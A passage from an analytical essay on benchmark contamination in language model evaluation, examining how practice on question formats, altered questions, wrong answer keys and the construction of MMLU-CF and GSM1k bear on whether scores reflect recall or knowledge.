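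Practice on other exams let the older models catch up, which suggests that the newer models' lead did not come from memorised MMLU questions. Two further experiments support this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and found a gap between the tuned and original versions similar to the one between newer and older models. They also ran two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in their usual form, where the tester measures the probability a model assigns to each answer without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this form. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, a gap of roughly the MMLU size appeared, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning again removed it.

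Conversely, when MMLU was given without the lettered options, the newer models' advantage was small and no longer significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. The MMLU result would be weaker evidence on its own, since a model that had memorised items in one format might fail to recall them in another, as the *Hubble* experiments found with WinoGrande.

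They report that the problem extends to MMLU-Pro and to chat models. It is less clear how much it still affects today's scores. The study includes no models from after 2024, and many of the older ones could hardly answer questions with lettered options. A model that scores 90% on MMLU-Pro has clearly mastered the format, as have its closest competitors, so the format should explain little of the difference between their scores. Practice on exam-style problems in chemistry or law could still explain some of it.

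### Whether such gains are inflation or learning

These gains can reasonably be called learning, because a model that improves on questions it has never seen has acquired something general, even if the skill is narrow. The older models in the MMLU comparison also seem to have had more knowledge than their scores reflected. Brief training on multiple-choice questions is unlikely to have taught them much law or medicine, so their low scores were partly due to trouble with the format. On this view, training on the test task removed an error from the scores.

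Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the question type to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a related objection to their own work: if developers can train models on every common kind of task, it may not matter in practice whether the models would cope with unfamiliar ones.

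The argument for calling these gains inflation is that people take an MMLU score as a sign of what a model knows. Few of them want a model to sit multiple-choice exams, so a 7-point rise that comes from practice with the format misleads them. A gain in a reasoning score is misleading in the same way if the model has improved only on one generator's murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues answer the objection about common tasks by saying that developers should then state openly that they trained for the test. They add that covering many familiar tasks may still not make a model able to handle new ones.

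Some training texts fall between a reworded test question and a new question of the same type. In GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found a test problem about the ages of Emil's relatives and a training problem about Diane's friends that differ mainly in the names and numbers. They worried that a model trained on such problems would memorise the pattern of the solution, and left open whether to count them as contamination. Factual questions raise the same difficulty. One of the 76 reworded MMLU questions asks which meat goes into a Reuben sandwich. The matching FLAN text describes the sandwich before asking the same thing, so it teaches both the fact and the test question.

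Gains from practice on the question type are real evidence that a model will do well on more questions of that type, but they inflate the score as a measure of knowledge or reasoning in general if they disappear when the format changes or the model is used for other work. Even a real gain can make a comparison between models misleading if only one developer provided the practice. A fair comparison then requires equally prepared models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal preparation changed the order of the models as well as their scores.

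### Why a hidden test misses these gains

Practice on a question type raises a model's score on a secret set of questions of that type as much as on the public test. Comparing the two scores can therefore detect only recall of specific questions.

In the MuSR experiment, for example, the model scored 66.0% before training. After training on exact copies of half the mysteries, it scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the half left out, a gain of more than 21 points on both. If the left-out half had been the hidden test, a tester without the earlier score would probably have concluded that exposure had added less than a point. For MBPP, training on exact copies left a gap of 14 points between the halves, which a hidden test would have shown.

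To detect the effect of practice, a tester has to change something the practice depended on. One option is a control benchmark that tests the same ability with a different kind of question, but this works only if the model scores well above chance on it. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice material corrects for the effect without first detecting it, but the tester needs access to the models and enough suitable material. A tester with only public practice questions may not be able to match a developer who paid for a large private collection.

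## Altering the questions to separate recall from knowledge

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly by recalling it or by applying knowledge of the subject. To distinguish the two, testers change a detail that recall would rely on, such as the letter of the correct option or the exact wording, while keeping the required knowledge the same. A fall in accuracy on the altered questions suggests that some of the original correct answers came from recall.

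Altering the questions requires neither the training data nor the model's probabilities, so it works on commercial models too. However, an alteration can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

### Reordering the options

The simplest alteration is to shuffle the options. If the right answer moves from B to D, a model that memorised the letter will still choose B, but one that memorised the text of the answer will still answer correctly, so shuffling detects only recall of letters. Many models lose accuracy on MMLU when testers shuffle the options, some much more than others.

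A preference for certain letters can have the same effect. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that models favour some answer letters, for example by guessing A when uncertain, and that this affects their MMLU scores. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to 20% of the questions, and on those it picks A 60% of the time and D 10% of the time. Its guesses add 12 points to its score if every correct answer is A, but only 2 if every correct answer is D. Averaging scores over many random answer orders removes most of this effect.

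Shuffling can also spoil a question, since an option such as "Both A and C" changes its meaning when the letters move.

After the answer options are reordered, a model's new errors are often more informative than the size of its drop in accuracy. If the model recalls the letter of the correct answer, then when it errs it should mostly choose the option that now has that letter. A model that errs for other reasons would choose that option in about a third of its errors when there are four options, and a ninth when there are ten.

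Small models can be sensitive to details unrelated to the subject being tested. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the length of MMLU's options, and the score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B ranged from 36 to 89. The model also tended to prefer longer distractors. A large drop in score after questions are altered is therefore not enough to show that a model had been recalling the answers.

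### Rewording the question

A paraphrase changes a question's wording but keeps the facts. It is an imperfect test for recall, because a model can still recall the answer to a reworded question. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the models scored above 80% on the originals. Models trained on the originals might likewise recall the answers to paraphrases.

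Indirect reference changes more of the question by replacing names with descriptions. For instance, "the Treaty of Versailles" might become "the treaty that formally ended the war between Germany and the Allied Powers in 1919". The model must then identify the treaty before it can answer, and it may fail to do so even if it knows the fact being tested.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, the March 2026 audit of MMLU, used both alterations. The auditors drew about 100 questions from six subjects, leaving out those already used in their web search. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect-reference version of each question, and six models answered all three versions.

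| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The auditors conclude that models rely partly on familiar wording, since average accuracy fell as the wording moved further from the original. But several of these figures are doubtful.

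The audit's results by subject put average accuracy on the original questions at 66.0%, not 61.5%, although both sets of results give 54.5% for indirect reference. The difference probably comes from the two GPT models. Every other score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but GPT-4o's 58.8% and GPT-4o mini's 52.9% do not. Both would match a whole number out of 102, so they may come from a different set of questions.

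If the subject results are right, the two GPT models averaged about 69% on the original questions, not 56%. GPT-4o's nine-point gain from paraphrasing would then probably disappear, and the average fall under indirect reference would be 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is implausible, since DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, got 67.7% on the same questions. The auditors' script probably misread R1's replies, as with the distractor test, though the auditors again attribute the result to "distributed memorization".

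*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistencies in how testers evaluate multiple-choice answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) kept the models' replies fixed and changed only the rule for replies without a readable answer, and accuracy moved by up to 22 points. A short limit on replies can also lower scores. In an MMLU run for *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models had 16 tokens for each reply, and wordy ones often ran out before they gave a letter, which counted as an error. If something similar happened to DeepSeek-R1, we can't infer anything about recall from its small drop under indirect reference.

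The average accuracy of the three remaining models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, fell from 76.0% to 63.5% on paraphrases and to 64.3% under indirect reference. These falls are larger than the audit's headline figures, but they don't grow as the wording moves further from the original, as they should if the auditors' explanation is right.

If recall alone explains the 12.5-point fall on paraphrases, it must have corrected about a third of the errors these models would otherwise have made on the original questions. This is possible. *BenchMarker* found 45% of its MMLU sample online, and if the same share had leaked to these models, they would need to have recalled the answers to about three quarters of the leaked questions.

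Faulty rewriting could explain much of the fall instead. The auditors don't describe checking that GPT-4o's rewritten questions kept the same correct answers. Under indirect reference, scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. Six models answered 16 questions in each subject, giving 96 answers, so a fall of 19.8 points is 19 answers. Three or four bad rewrites that misled most of the models would be enough to cause a fall of that size.

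Rewording can easily spoil questions in both subjects. One detail can decide a legal case. The ethics questions ask whether actions are morally wrong, and the answer may depend on how the writer describes them. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it had worded itself.

As further support, the auditors say that accuracy fell most in the subjects with the highest contamination. But the three subjects with the largest falls, professional law, moral scenarios and college computer science, are all missing from the audit's list of the 15 most contaminated subjects. The auditors instead cite contamination rates for related subjects, such as philosophy and accounting.

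### Replacing the correct option

To test for recall of the answer's text, a tester can replace the correct option with "none of the others". A model that relies on memorised text may then pick a familiar distractor, while one that works out the answer should choose the new option. MMLU-CF, a rebuilt version of MMLU, uses three rewriting rules in a similar attempt to defeat memorisation.

However, this alteration changes the task, because the model now has to reject every alternative instead of just recognising one right answer. Góral and Wiśnios (2024) found that models' performance fell by 55% on average when none of the options was correct. Their test differed slightly because it had no valid choice such as "none of the others", but the result suggests that models tend not to reject a whole list. The education rubric that Balepur and colleagues use to judge questions counts "none of the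 above" as a writing flaw.

Some questions also gain a new right answer when the correct option is deleted. If a question asks which of four countries has the most people, deleting the correct one makes the second most populous country the right answer. Calculations are safer, because if the answer is 38/400, no other option can be right. In MMLU-Pro, a second correct answer may also remain after the deletion, since Balepur and colleagues found that its model-written distractors are sometimes correct.

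### Reducing the question to its parts

*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TrinEval, which replaces the whole question with three short entries: an entity, an attribute and any necessary context. A question about which country sold Alaska to the United States might become "Alaska", "the country that sold it to the United States" and "1867".

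A language model writes the three entries and then checks whether they contain everything needed to answer the question and nothing unnecessary. If they fail the check, the model revises them once, and if they fail again, the researchers discard the question. The answer options do not change.

Out of about 14,000 questions, GPT-4o produced acceptable rewrites of 4,645 and Qwen-Max of 4,343. Each model then answered the original and rewritten versions of its own set. The published counts imply that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 90.1%, while Qwen-Max's rose from 88.8% to 92.4%. Three people checked 112 of the rewritten questions and rated them above 4 out of 5 on average for preserving the knowledge needed to answer.

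The results suggest that these two models did not depend on the original wording of the questions. The models could still have recognised memorised answers, because the options were unchanged. The set is also selective, since about two thirds of the questions failed the check. The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so its rewrites may contain hints, which might explain Qwen-Max's gain.

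Xu and colleagues conclude from small models that the more a model memorises, the worse it performs. They counted a question as memorised if the model could reproduce its options exactly. Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, could do this for 909 to 982 questions, and their accuracy on these was 47.2% lower on average than on the rest.

Repeated options could account for this. MMLU's moral scenarios subject has 895 test questions that all use the same four options, so a model can copy the options from the solved examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues say they removed questions with repeated options, but their set has 14,006 questions, only 36 fewer than the full MMLU test. If the moral scenarios questions stayed in, they could make up most of the "memorised" group, and the low accuracy might only mean that small models do badly on that subject.

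The team also sorted the questions on a five-by-five grid. One axis was Min-K% Prob, the measure of familiar text described earlier, and the other was the probability the model assigned to the correct letter in the TrinEval version. For Llama 2, they report a correlation of −0.78 between memorisation and capability, but they calculated it only from the questions in two opposite corners of the grid. This selection creates a strong correlation by itself. If the two measures were unrelated and the questions were spread evenly over the grid, those corners would still give about −0.87.

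With larger corners, the team found −0.81, while selection alone would give about −0.57 under the same assumptions, so some real relationship may remain. Their figure of 19.6% for memorised knowledge is unreliable because they describe it in the abstract as the share the models learned by rote, but in the results section as the share the models had genuinely mastered.

### Showing the options without the question

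If the tester removes the question and shows only the options, a model that knows the subject should do little better than chance, while one that has memorised the item may still pick the right answer. In this test, a high score rather than a drop is the warning sign of memorisation.

Cao, Pan and colleagues found in *Does Question Really Matter?* that many models score well above chance on this test, but recall is only one explanation. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink container, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer it correctly.

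To tell these cases apart, they ask the model to guess the missing question, and another model compares the guess with the original. If the model answers correctly but guesses the wrong question, they treat that as a sign of a shortcut. A correct guess is less suggestive of a shortcut, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised the question could also supply it. Reproducing a long, unusual question exactly would be much stronger evidence of recall than choosing the correct option.

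In MMLU-Pro, differences in style between the original correct answers and the model-written distractors might also reveal the right option to a model that has never seen the question.

### Altering questions that no model has seen

Models also give inconsistent answers to different versions of new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary text and image prompts built from newly written questions. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

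The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Because the questions were new, the drop is unlikely to come from models failing to recall questions they had already seen.

Much of this fall comes from the stricter scoring. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each of four prompts correctly, it will get all four right only 89% of the time. The result still shows that a model can answer one version of a question correctly and fail another without having seen either, but it doesn't show that the variants were harder on average.

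Such inconsistency is probably rarer in MMLU, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once.

This inconsistency can mislead a tester who alters only the questions a model first answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky, so accuracy tends to fall on the second attempt whether or not the model had seen the questions. The tester should also alter the questions the model got wrong, so that new correct answers can offset new errors.

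Even then, the tester needs to know how much accuracy the alteration costs without any exposure. The solution is to alter a group of unexposed questions in the same way and compare the two falls. This is called a difference of differences:

effect of recall = (fall on old questions) − (fall on unexposed questions)

Suppose a model has these scores on 1,000 public questions and 1,000 new ones:

| Questions | Original version | Altered version | Fall |
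|---|---|---|---|
| Old, public | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| New, unexposed | 82% | 77% | 5 points |

The alteration lowers scores by 8 points on the old questions and by 5 on questions the model has never seen, so the estimated effect of recall is 3 points. Using the old questions alone would give an estimate of 8. Comparing the two groups' original versions would give 6, but that figure includes any difference in difficulty between the groups. The difference of differences assumes that the alteration would lower scores by about the same amount on both groups without exposure, but the groups don't have to be equally hard.

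The estimate is still imprecise. If about 15% of the answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, each group's fall in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between the two falls has a standard error of about 1.7. An estimate of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points with 5,000 questions in each group, but 5.5 with 96, the number in most of the audit's results. The audit had no unexposed group, so it can't separate the effect of recall from the effect of rewording.

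This design also underestimates recall if the model can still use what it memorized after the tester alters the question. For example, a model that remembers the text of the answer might still pick it after the options are shuffled. Like a hidden test, the design doesn't detect gains from training on the question type.

Older results may not apply to current models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports on work by Owen Queen and James Zou, who retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 of them. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. A drop in score measured on Llama 2 or GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would respond, and a tester has to repeat the experiment on that model.

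### Questions with a wrong answer key

Questions whose answer key is wrong can separate recall from knowledge without being rewritten, because a model should match the key if it has memorised it but not if it knows the subject.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that experts rechecked. Some of the errors they found arose in copying, where, for example, the original exam gives B as the answer but MMLU gives C. These items are the most useful for detecting recall, because a model could have learned the wrong answer only from MMLU or a copy of it.

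Other wrong keys may reflect errors that are common in ordinary text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about documents, such as EU regulations, whose publishers had corrected serious errors. Of the 295 answers, 127 gave either the erroneous or the corrected version, and 57 of those gave the erroneous one. A model that has never seen the exam can therefore agree with a wrong key because it was trained on an outdated source.

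On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of wrong answer keys in MMLU. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of those.

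Yue and Vance selected these 69 questions because every model disagreed with the key, which excluded any question on which a model recited the wrong key. The 69 questions are therefore not evidence that models don't memorise keys.

The same selection makes the 63 errors a poor guide to how common wrong answer keys are in MMLU. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives an example from VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images. By a strict standard, 13% of all VQA v2 questions had disputed answers, compared with 53% of the questions that every model got wrong.

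Agreement among models does not prove that an answer key is wrong, either. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined medical questions that all 12 of its models had missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, but an AI auditor and a second reviewer both faulted the key on only 59.

The recall test would be fairer if it started with the 85 questions in Yue and Vance's comparison whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, since the experts did not choose them by whether these 12 models agreed. On 34 of these questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which was not the wrong key, so no model can have reproduced more than 51 of the 85 wrong keys, or 60%. On the other 51, at least one model may have chosen the wrong key, or the models may have split between other options. The 60% limit is therefore too loose to be of much use, and a proper test would need the number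 of wrong keys each model reproduced.

The tester would then compare that count with the count for a similar model that had not seen the exam, because models also choose wrong keys by mistake. If the exposed model chose 12 of the 85 wrong keys and the unexposed model chose 6, recall would account for 6 extra matches, or about 7.6% of the 79 questions on which the unexposed model did not match the key. If recall corrected the same share of errors on the rest of the exam, a score of 90% would be inflated by about 0.8 points. With so few questions, however, a difference of six could be due to chance.

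The estimate may also be too low, because a model that has memorized a wrong key may still give the right answer if it has the knowledge to do so. When it lacks the knowledge to answer an ordinary question, it has no other answer to compete with the memorized one.

Publishing the corrections gradually weakens the test, because a later model may train on MMLU-Redux or on Yue and Vance's data and memorise the corrected key. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that knows the subject.

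## How MMLU-CF was built and what its lower scores show

Another response to leaked questions is to replace the benchmark. In December 2024, researchers at Microsoft released MMLU-CF, a set of 20,000 four-option questions. The "CF" stands for "contamination-free". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but only 73.4% on MMLU-CF, and people often quote the 14.6-point difference as the amount by which exposure to the questions had inflated the older score. The blog tianpan.co (2026), for example, contrasts real command of academic questions with being "reliably correct when you've seen the question before".

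*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting new questions, deliberately selecting harder ones and then altering them. This differs from the blog's description of MMLU-CF as a version of MMLU with the suspicious questions swapped out. Each of the three steps could lower scores even without contamination, and the published results can be used to separate some of their effects.

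### From 2.7 million questions to 20,000

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collection from public websites | 2.7 million |
| Cleaning | 1.66 million |
| Sampling by difficulty and subject | 50,000 |
| Review by three models | 20,000 |
| Rewriting and division into halves | 10,000 public, 10,000 closed |

The team searched more than 200 billion web documents for multiple-choice questions with answers. The questions came from over 3,000 web domains, which the team keeps secret. The team then removed duplicates, non-English questions, very short or long questions, and those with missing options or no usable answer.

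GPT-4o then rated the new questions' difficulty from 0 to 9. It had rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4, so the team sampled the new ones to make their difficulty follow a bell curve centred on 6. They also balanced the subjects and preferred questions that came with explanations. Next, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude scored each question from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy, and the team kept those that averaged more than 4.

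The last stage applied three rules meant to defeat memorisation. GPT-4o reworded each question, and the team shuffled the options. Then, with 50% probability, they replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices", which became the correct answer if it replaced the correct option. They skipped this last rule for questions that already ended with "None of the above" or "All of the above".

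In the team's example, "What is the rule h\*x = x\*h called?" becomes "What is the term for the rule h\*x = x\*h?". The correct option, "Commutativity rule", moves from A to C, and "None of the other choices" replaces "Associativity rule".

Three volunteers compared 100 reworded questions with the originals and judged about 99% of the rewordings successful. The team also reviewed 200 questions that the three models had approved, and raised the questions' accuracy from 86% to 99.5%. The paper does not make clear whether anyone corrected the thousands of questions outside this sample. If 14% of the finished exam were faulty, even a model with perfect knowledge of every subject could lose up to 14 points.

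Some sample questions in the paper have doubtful answer keys. The only correct answer to a question about what functions a diode can perform is given as "Demodulator", although "Rectifier" is also an option and is a diode's best-known use. Another question has three commonly cited advantages of electron beam welding and "All of these" as its options, but its key is "Welds are clean".

### Detecting leaks with a public and a closed half

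The two halves of MMLU-CF have similar subjects and difficulty. The team published one half and kept the other closed, so that later leaks would show up as a difference between the scores:

gap = accuracy on the public half − accuracy on the closed half

If a future model scored 80% on the public half and 75% on the closed half, the gap would suggest that exposure had inflated the public score by about five points, but the closed score would still be usable.

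The published results provide a baseline, since they come from models trained before or around the time of the release. With five solved examples in the prompt, 43 of the 50 models had a gap of less than one point in either direction, and the largest gap was 1.5 points. (The paper's text gives the share below one point as 96%, but these results put it at 86%.)

Chance alone would produce gaps of roughly this size. For a model with 73% accuracy, the difference between two sets of 10,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 1.2 points would not be surprising. Exposure to the public questions would have to correct nearly 5% of the model's errors on that half to create a gap that large, so smaller leaks could easily go unnoticed.

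Zhao and colleagues take the small gaps as evidence that the models had not seen the public half, but the gaps are better evidence that the halves are equally hard. Both halves come from public websites, so a model trained on those websites could recall answers from both equally well, and the gap would stay near zero.

### Where the 14.6 points come from

The team measured three models' accuracy on the new questions before applying any of the rules, and again after adding each rule. The figures in brackets are the changes from the row above.

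| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 68.1% | 71.4% | 88.0% |
| New questions, unaltered | 63.8% (−4.3) | 65.3% (−6.1) | 79.8% (−8.2) |
| Reworded | 62.3% (−1.5) | 63.1% (−2.2) | 78.6% (−1.2) |
| Options also shuffled | 61.8% (−0.5) | 62.8% (−0.3) | 77.9% (−0.7) |
| Some options also replaced | 57.1% (−4.7) | 58.2% (−4.6) | 73.4% (−4.5) |

More than half of GPT-4o's drop in score comes from using different questions. Rewording and shuffling account for only 1.9 points, and Zhao and colleagues intended these changes to keep the difficulty the same. Replacing options accounts for another 4.5 points, but they acknowledge that this makes the questions harder.

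The replacement rule removes the correct option from about one question in eight. If the whole 4.5-point fall came from those questions, GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell by about 36 points. Góral and Wiśnios found that models often fail to reject a whole list of wrong options, so a fall that large could happen without memorisation.

The rule can also create wrong answer keys. In one sample question about which structure is smallest, the options include a hydrogen atom, a mitochondrion and a viroid (a tiny infectious particle). Replacing "Hydrogen atom" would have made the viroid the right answer and the key wrong.

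### Why the new questions are harder to answer

The 8.2-point fall on the unaltered new questions is the hardest part to interpret. It could partly reflect inflated MMLU scores, but the new questions also differ from MMLU's in difficulty, subject and quality.

The team tried to make the exam harder, but GPT-4o's ratings may be a poor measure of difficulty. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared such ratings with students' results on questions from a US national assessment and found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.15. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports better results for GPT-4.1 on a reading and writing test, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect. But all the language models it tested had trouble identifying hard questions. Questions that are hard for students may be easy for models, so neither result shows how much the sampling lowered GPT-4o's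 score.

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao and colleagues report that the questions' difficulty ratings rose after they replaced some of the options. But the rating prompt they publish includes only the question, which replacing options doesn't change.

The mix of subjects also affects the overall score. GPT-4o's 73.4% is a simple average of its scores in 14 subject groups. It averaged about 57% in mathematics, engineering and computer science, and about 78% in the other groups, so shifting ten percentage points of weight from those three subjects to the rest would raise its overall score by about two points.

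Poorly written questions can also lower scores. Balepur and colleagues found that ten models averaged 77% on MMLU questions that broke at least two rules for writing good questions, compared with 83% on the others. MMLU-CF's questions were collected automatically from thousands of websites and could contain more such flaws than MMLU's, or the review by models could have removed many of them.

How much of the 8.2 points reflects greater exposure to MMLU depends on how much harder the new questions are for a model that has seen neither set. To find out, the team would need to test a model known to have seen neither set, or give both sets to people with similar expertise.

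Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores on MMLU-CF to both the rules and the difficulty sampling. The 2024 version of *MMLU-CF* says that GPT-4o's lower score reflects the new exam's difficulty as well as its freedom from contamination. The popular reading of the 14.6-point gap leaves out the difficulty.

### Applying the same rules to MMLU

Zhao and colleagues have a stronger argument that MMLU is more contaminated than the new questions. In the published version, they also applied the three rules to MMLU, and accuracy fell further than on the new questions. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, with the new questions as the comparison group.

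| Fall in accuracy, in points | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all three rules | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| New questions, all three rules | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Difference, all three rules | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Difference, rewording and shuffling only | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

For GPT-4o, the extra fall on MMLU is 1.8 points, about an eighth of the 14.6-point gap. (That the rules cost it 8.2 points on MMLU, the same as the change of questions did, is a coincidence.)

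The estimate is small but probably not just noise. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* measured how often altering an MMLU question changed whether a model answered it correctly, using models that showed no sign of contamination. Shuffling the options changed the result on about 19% of questions, and a combination of six alterations changed it on 31%. At those rates, the difference between the two falls would have a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. GPT-4o's 1.8 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 1.1 points from rewording and shuffling alone could. All three models show the same pattern, but their results are not independent because they answered the same questions.

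Different test settings could also explain part of the result. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, warn that developers often produce MMLU scores in inconsistent ways. The MMLU scores in *MMLU-CF* also come from a mix of sources and settings. Some Qwen scores come from the developer's website and a corrected version of the exam, while one Llama score comes from a test with written reasoning and no solved examples. If GPT-4o's 88.0% also came from a different setup, its first drop on MMLU would include the effect of changing the settings.

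Starting the comparison after the rewording step avoids this problem. GPT-4o then lost 6.3 points on MMLU and 5.2 on the new questions, which reduces the difference to 1.1 points. The differences for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B are 1.5 and 2.0 points. But this comparison also leaves out any recall that rewording had already disrupted.

GPT-4o's higher starting score on MMLU may also explain part of its larger drop there. If the rules turn the same share of right answers into wrong ones on both sets of questions, the set with the higher starting score loses more points. The rules reduced GPT-4o's score on the new questions by 8.0% of its starting value. The same proportional loss on MMLU would be 7.1 points, leaving 1.1 points of the 8.2-point drop unexplained.

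Rewriting may also affect the two sets of questions differently. The new questions had passed a clarity check by three models, whereas MMLU's went through no such review. Rewording is more likely to spoil an ambiguous question, so the rules could do more damage to MMLU even if no model had seen either set.

### How the comparison could miss recall

The problems so far would make the estimate of recall too high, but others would make it too low. The new questions were already public, so they are not a truly unexposed comparison group. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on them, which is why they added the rules. If a model recalled answers to some of the new questions, the rules would disrupt that recall too, and subtracting the resulting fall in scores would hide some of the effect of recall on MMLU scores.

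Models can also still recall much of what they have memorised after the rules are applied. In a controlled test, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* fine-tuned models on benchmark questions mixed with 20,000 other examples. The fine-tuning changed whether the models answered correctly on 11.8% of the original MMLU questions. The figure was still 11.8% when the researchers altered the questions' sentence structure, and 10.9% when they shuffled the options. Some of these changes may be side effects of fine-tuning, but the small differences suggest that a model can use what it has memorised despite such alterations. The experiment did not test replacing options with "None of the other choices".

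Zhao and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by giving 40 models 1,000 questions from each benchmark without the answer options and counting how often each model reproduced the original options exactly. About four models did so for 1–5% of the MMLU questions, and the rest for less than 1%. On MMLU-CF, every model stayed below 0.2%. This supports the view that some models had seen more of MMLU than of MMLU-CF, though the rates are low.

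The extra 1.8-point drop on MMLU is therefore modest evidence that GPT-4o recalled more answers there. If recall caused the whole difference, exposure would have prevented about 13% of the errors GPT-4o would otherwise have made on MMLU. The total effect of exposure could be larger, because the rules may miss some recall, or smaller, because they may lower MMLU scores more for reasons unrelated to recall.

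### Models as reviewers of their own exam

GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude helped choose the questions by scoring them, and the team later tested GPT and Gemini models on the questions that passed. A question needed an average score above 4, so a 2 from one reviewing model removed it even if the other two gave it the top score of 5. A model that wrongly disagreed with the answer key could remove a good question that it would have got wrong. This would raise the reviewing models' scores and make GPT-4o's drop from MMLU to MMLU-CF look smaller than it should.

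Other work has found that models can favour themselves when they help to build a test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write translation tests and grade the results, and the bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in benchmarks that models generate.

The effect is probably weaker in MMLU-CF, because the models selected and edited existing questions, and a fixed answer key determined the scores. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have gained much of an advantage from doing the rewording either, since on MMLU the rewording lowered its score by 1.9 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.8 points. The effect of the quality review is harder to judge, because the paper gives no scores for the questions that the reviewers rejected.

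## Fresh, hidden and generated questions

MMLU-CF's questions are both newer and harder than MMLU's, so a model's lower score on them reflects the added difficulty as well as the lack of prior exposure. Other teams have tried to get questions that models haven't seen by matching the style and difficulty of an old exam, drawing on material newer than the models, keeping questions secret, having models write new ones, or rewriting old ones.

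### GSM1k, a close copy of GSM8K

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wanted the two sets to be so alike that if a model scored lower on GSM1k, the cause would have to be its exposure to GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems and barred them from using language models.

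Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same estimated number of steps and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. Reviewers checked it, and other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. After a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 drafts remained. The team then dropped 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $149 per finished problem.

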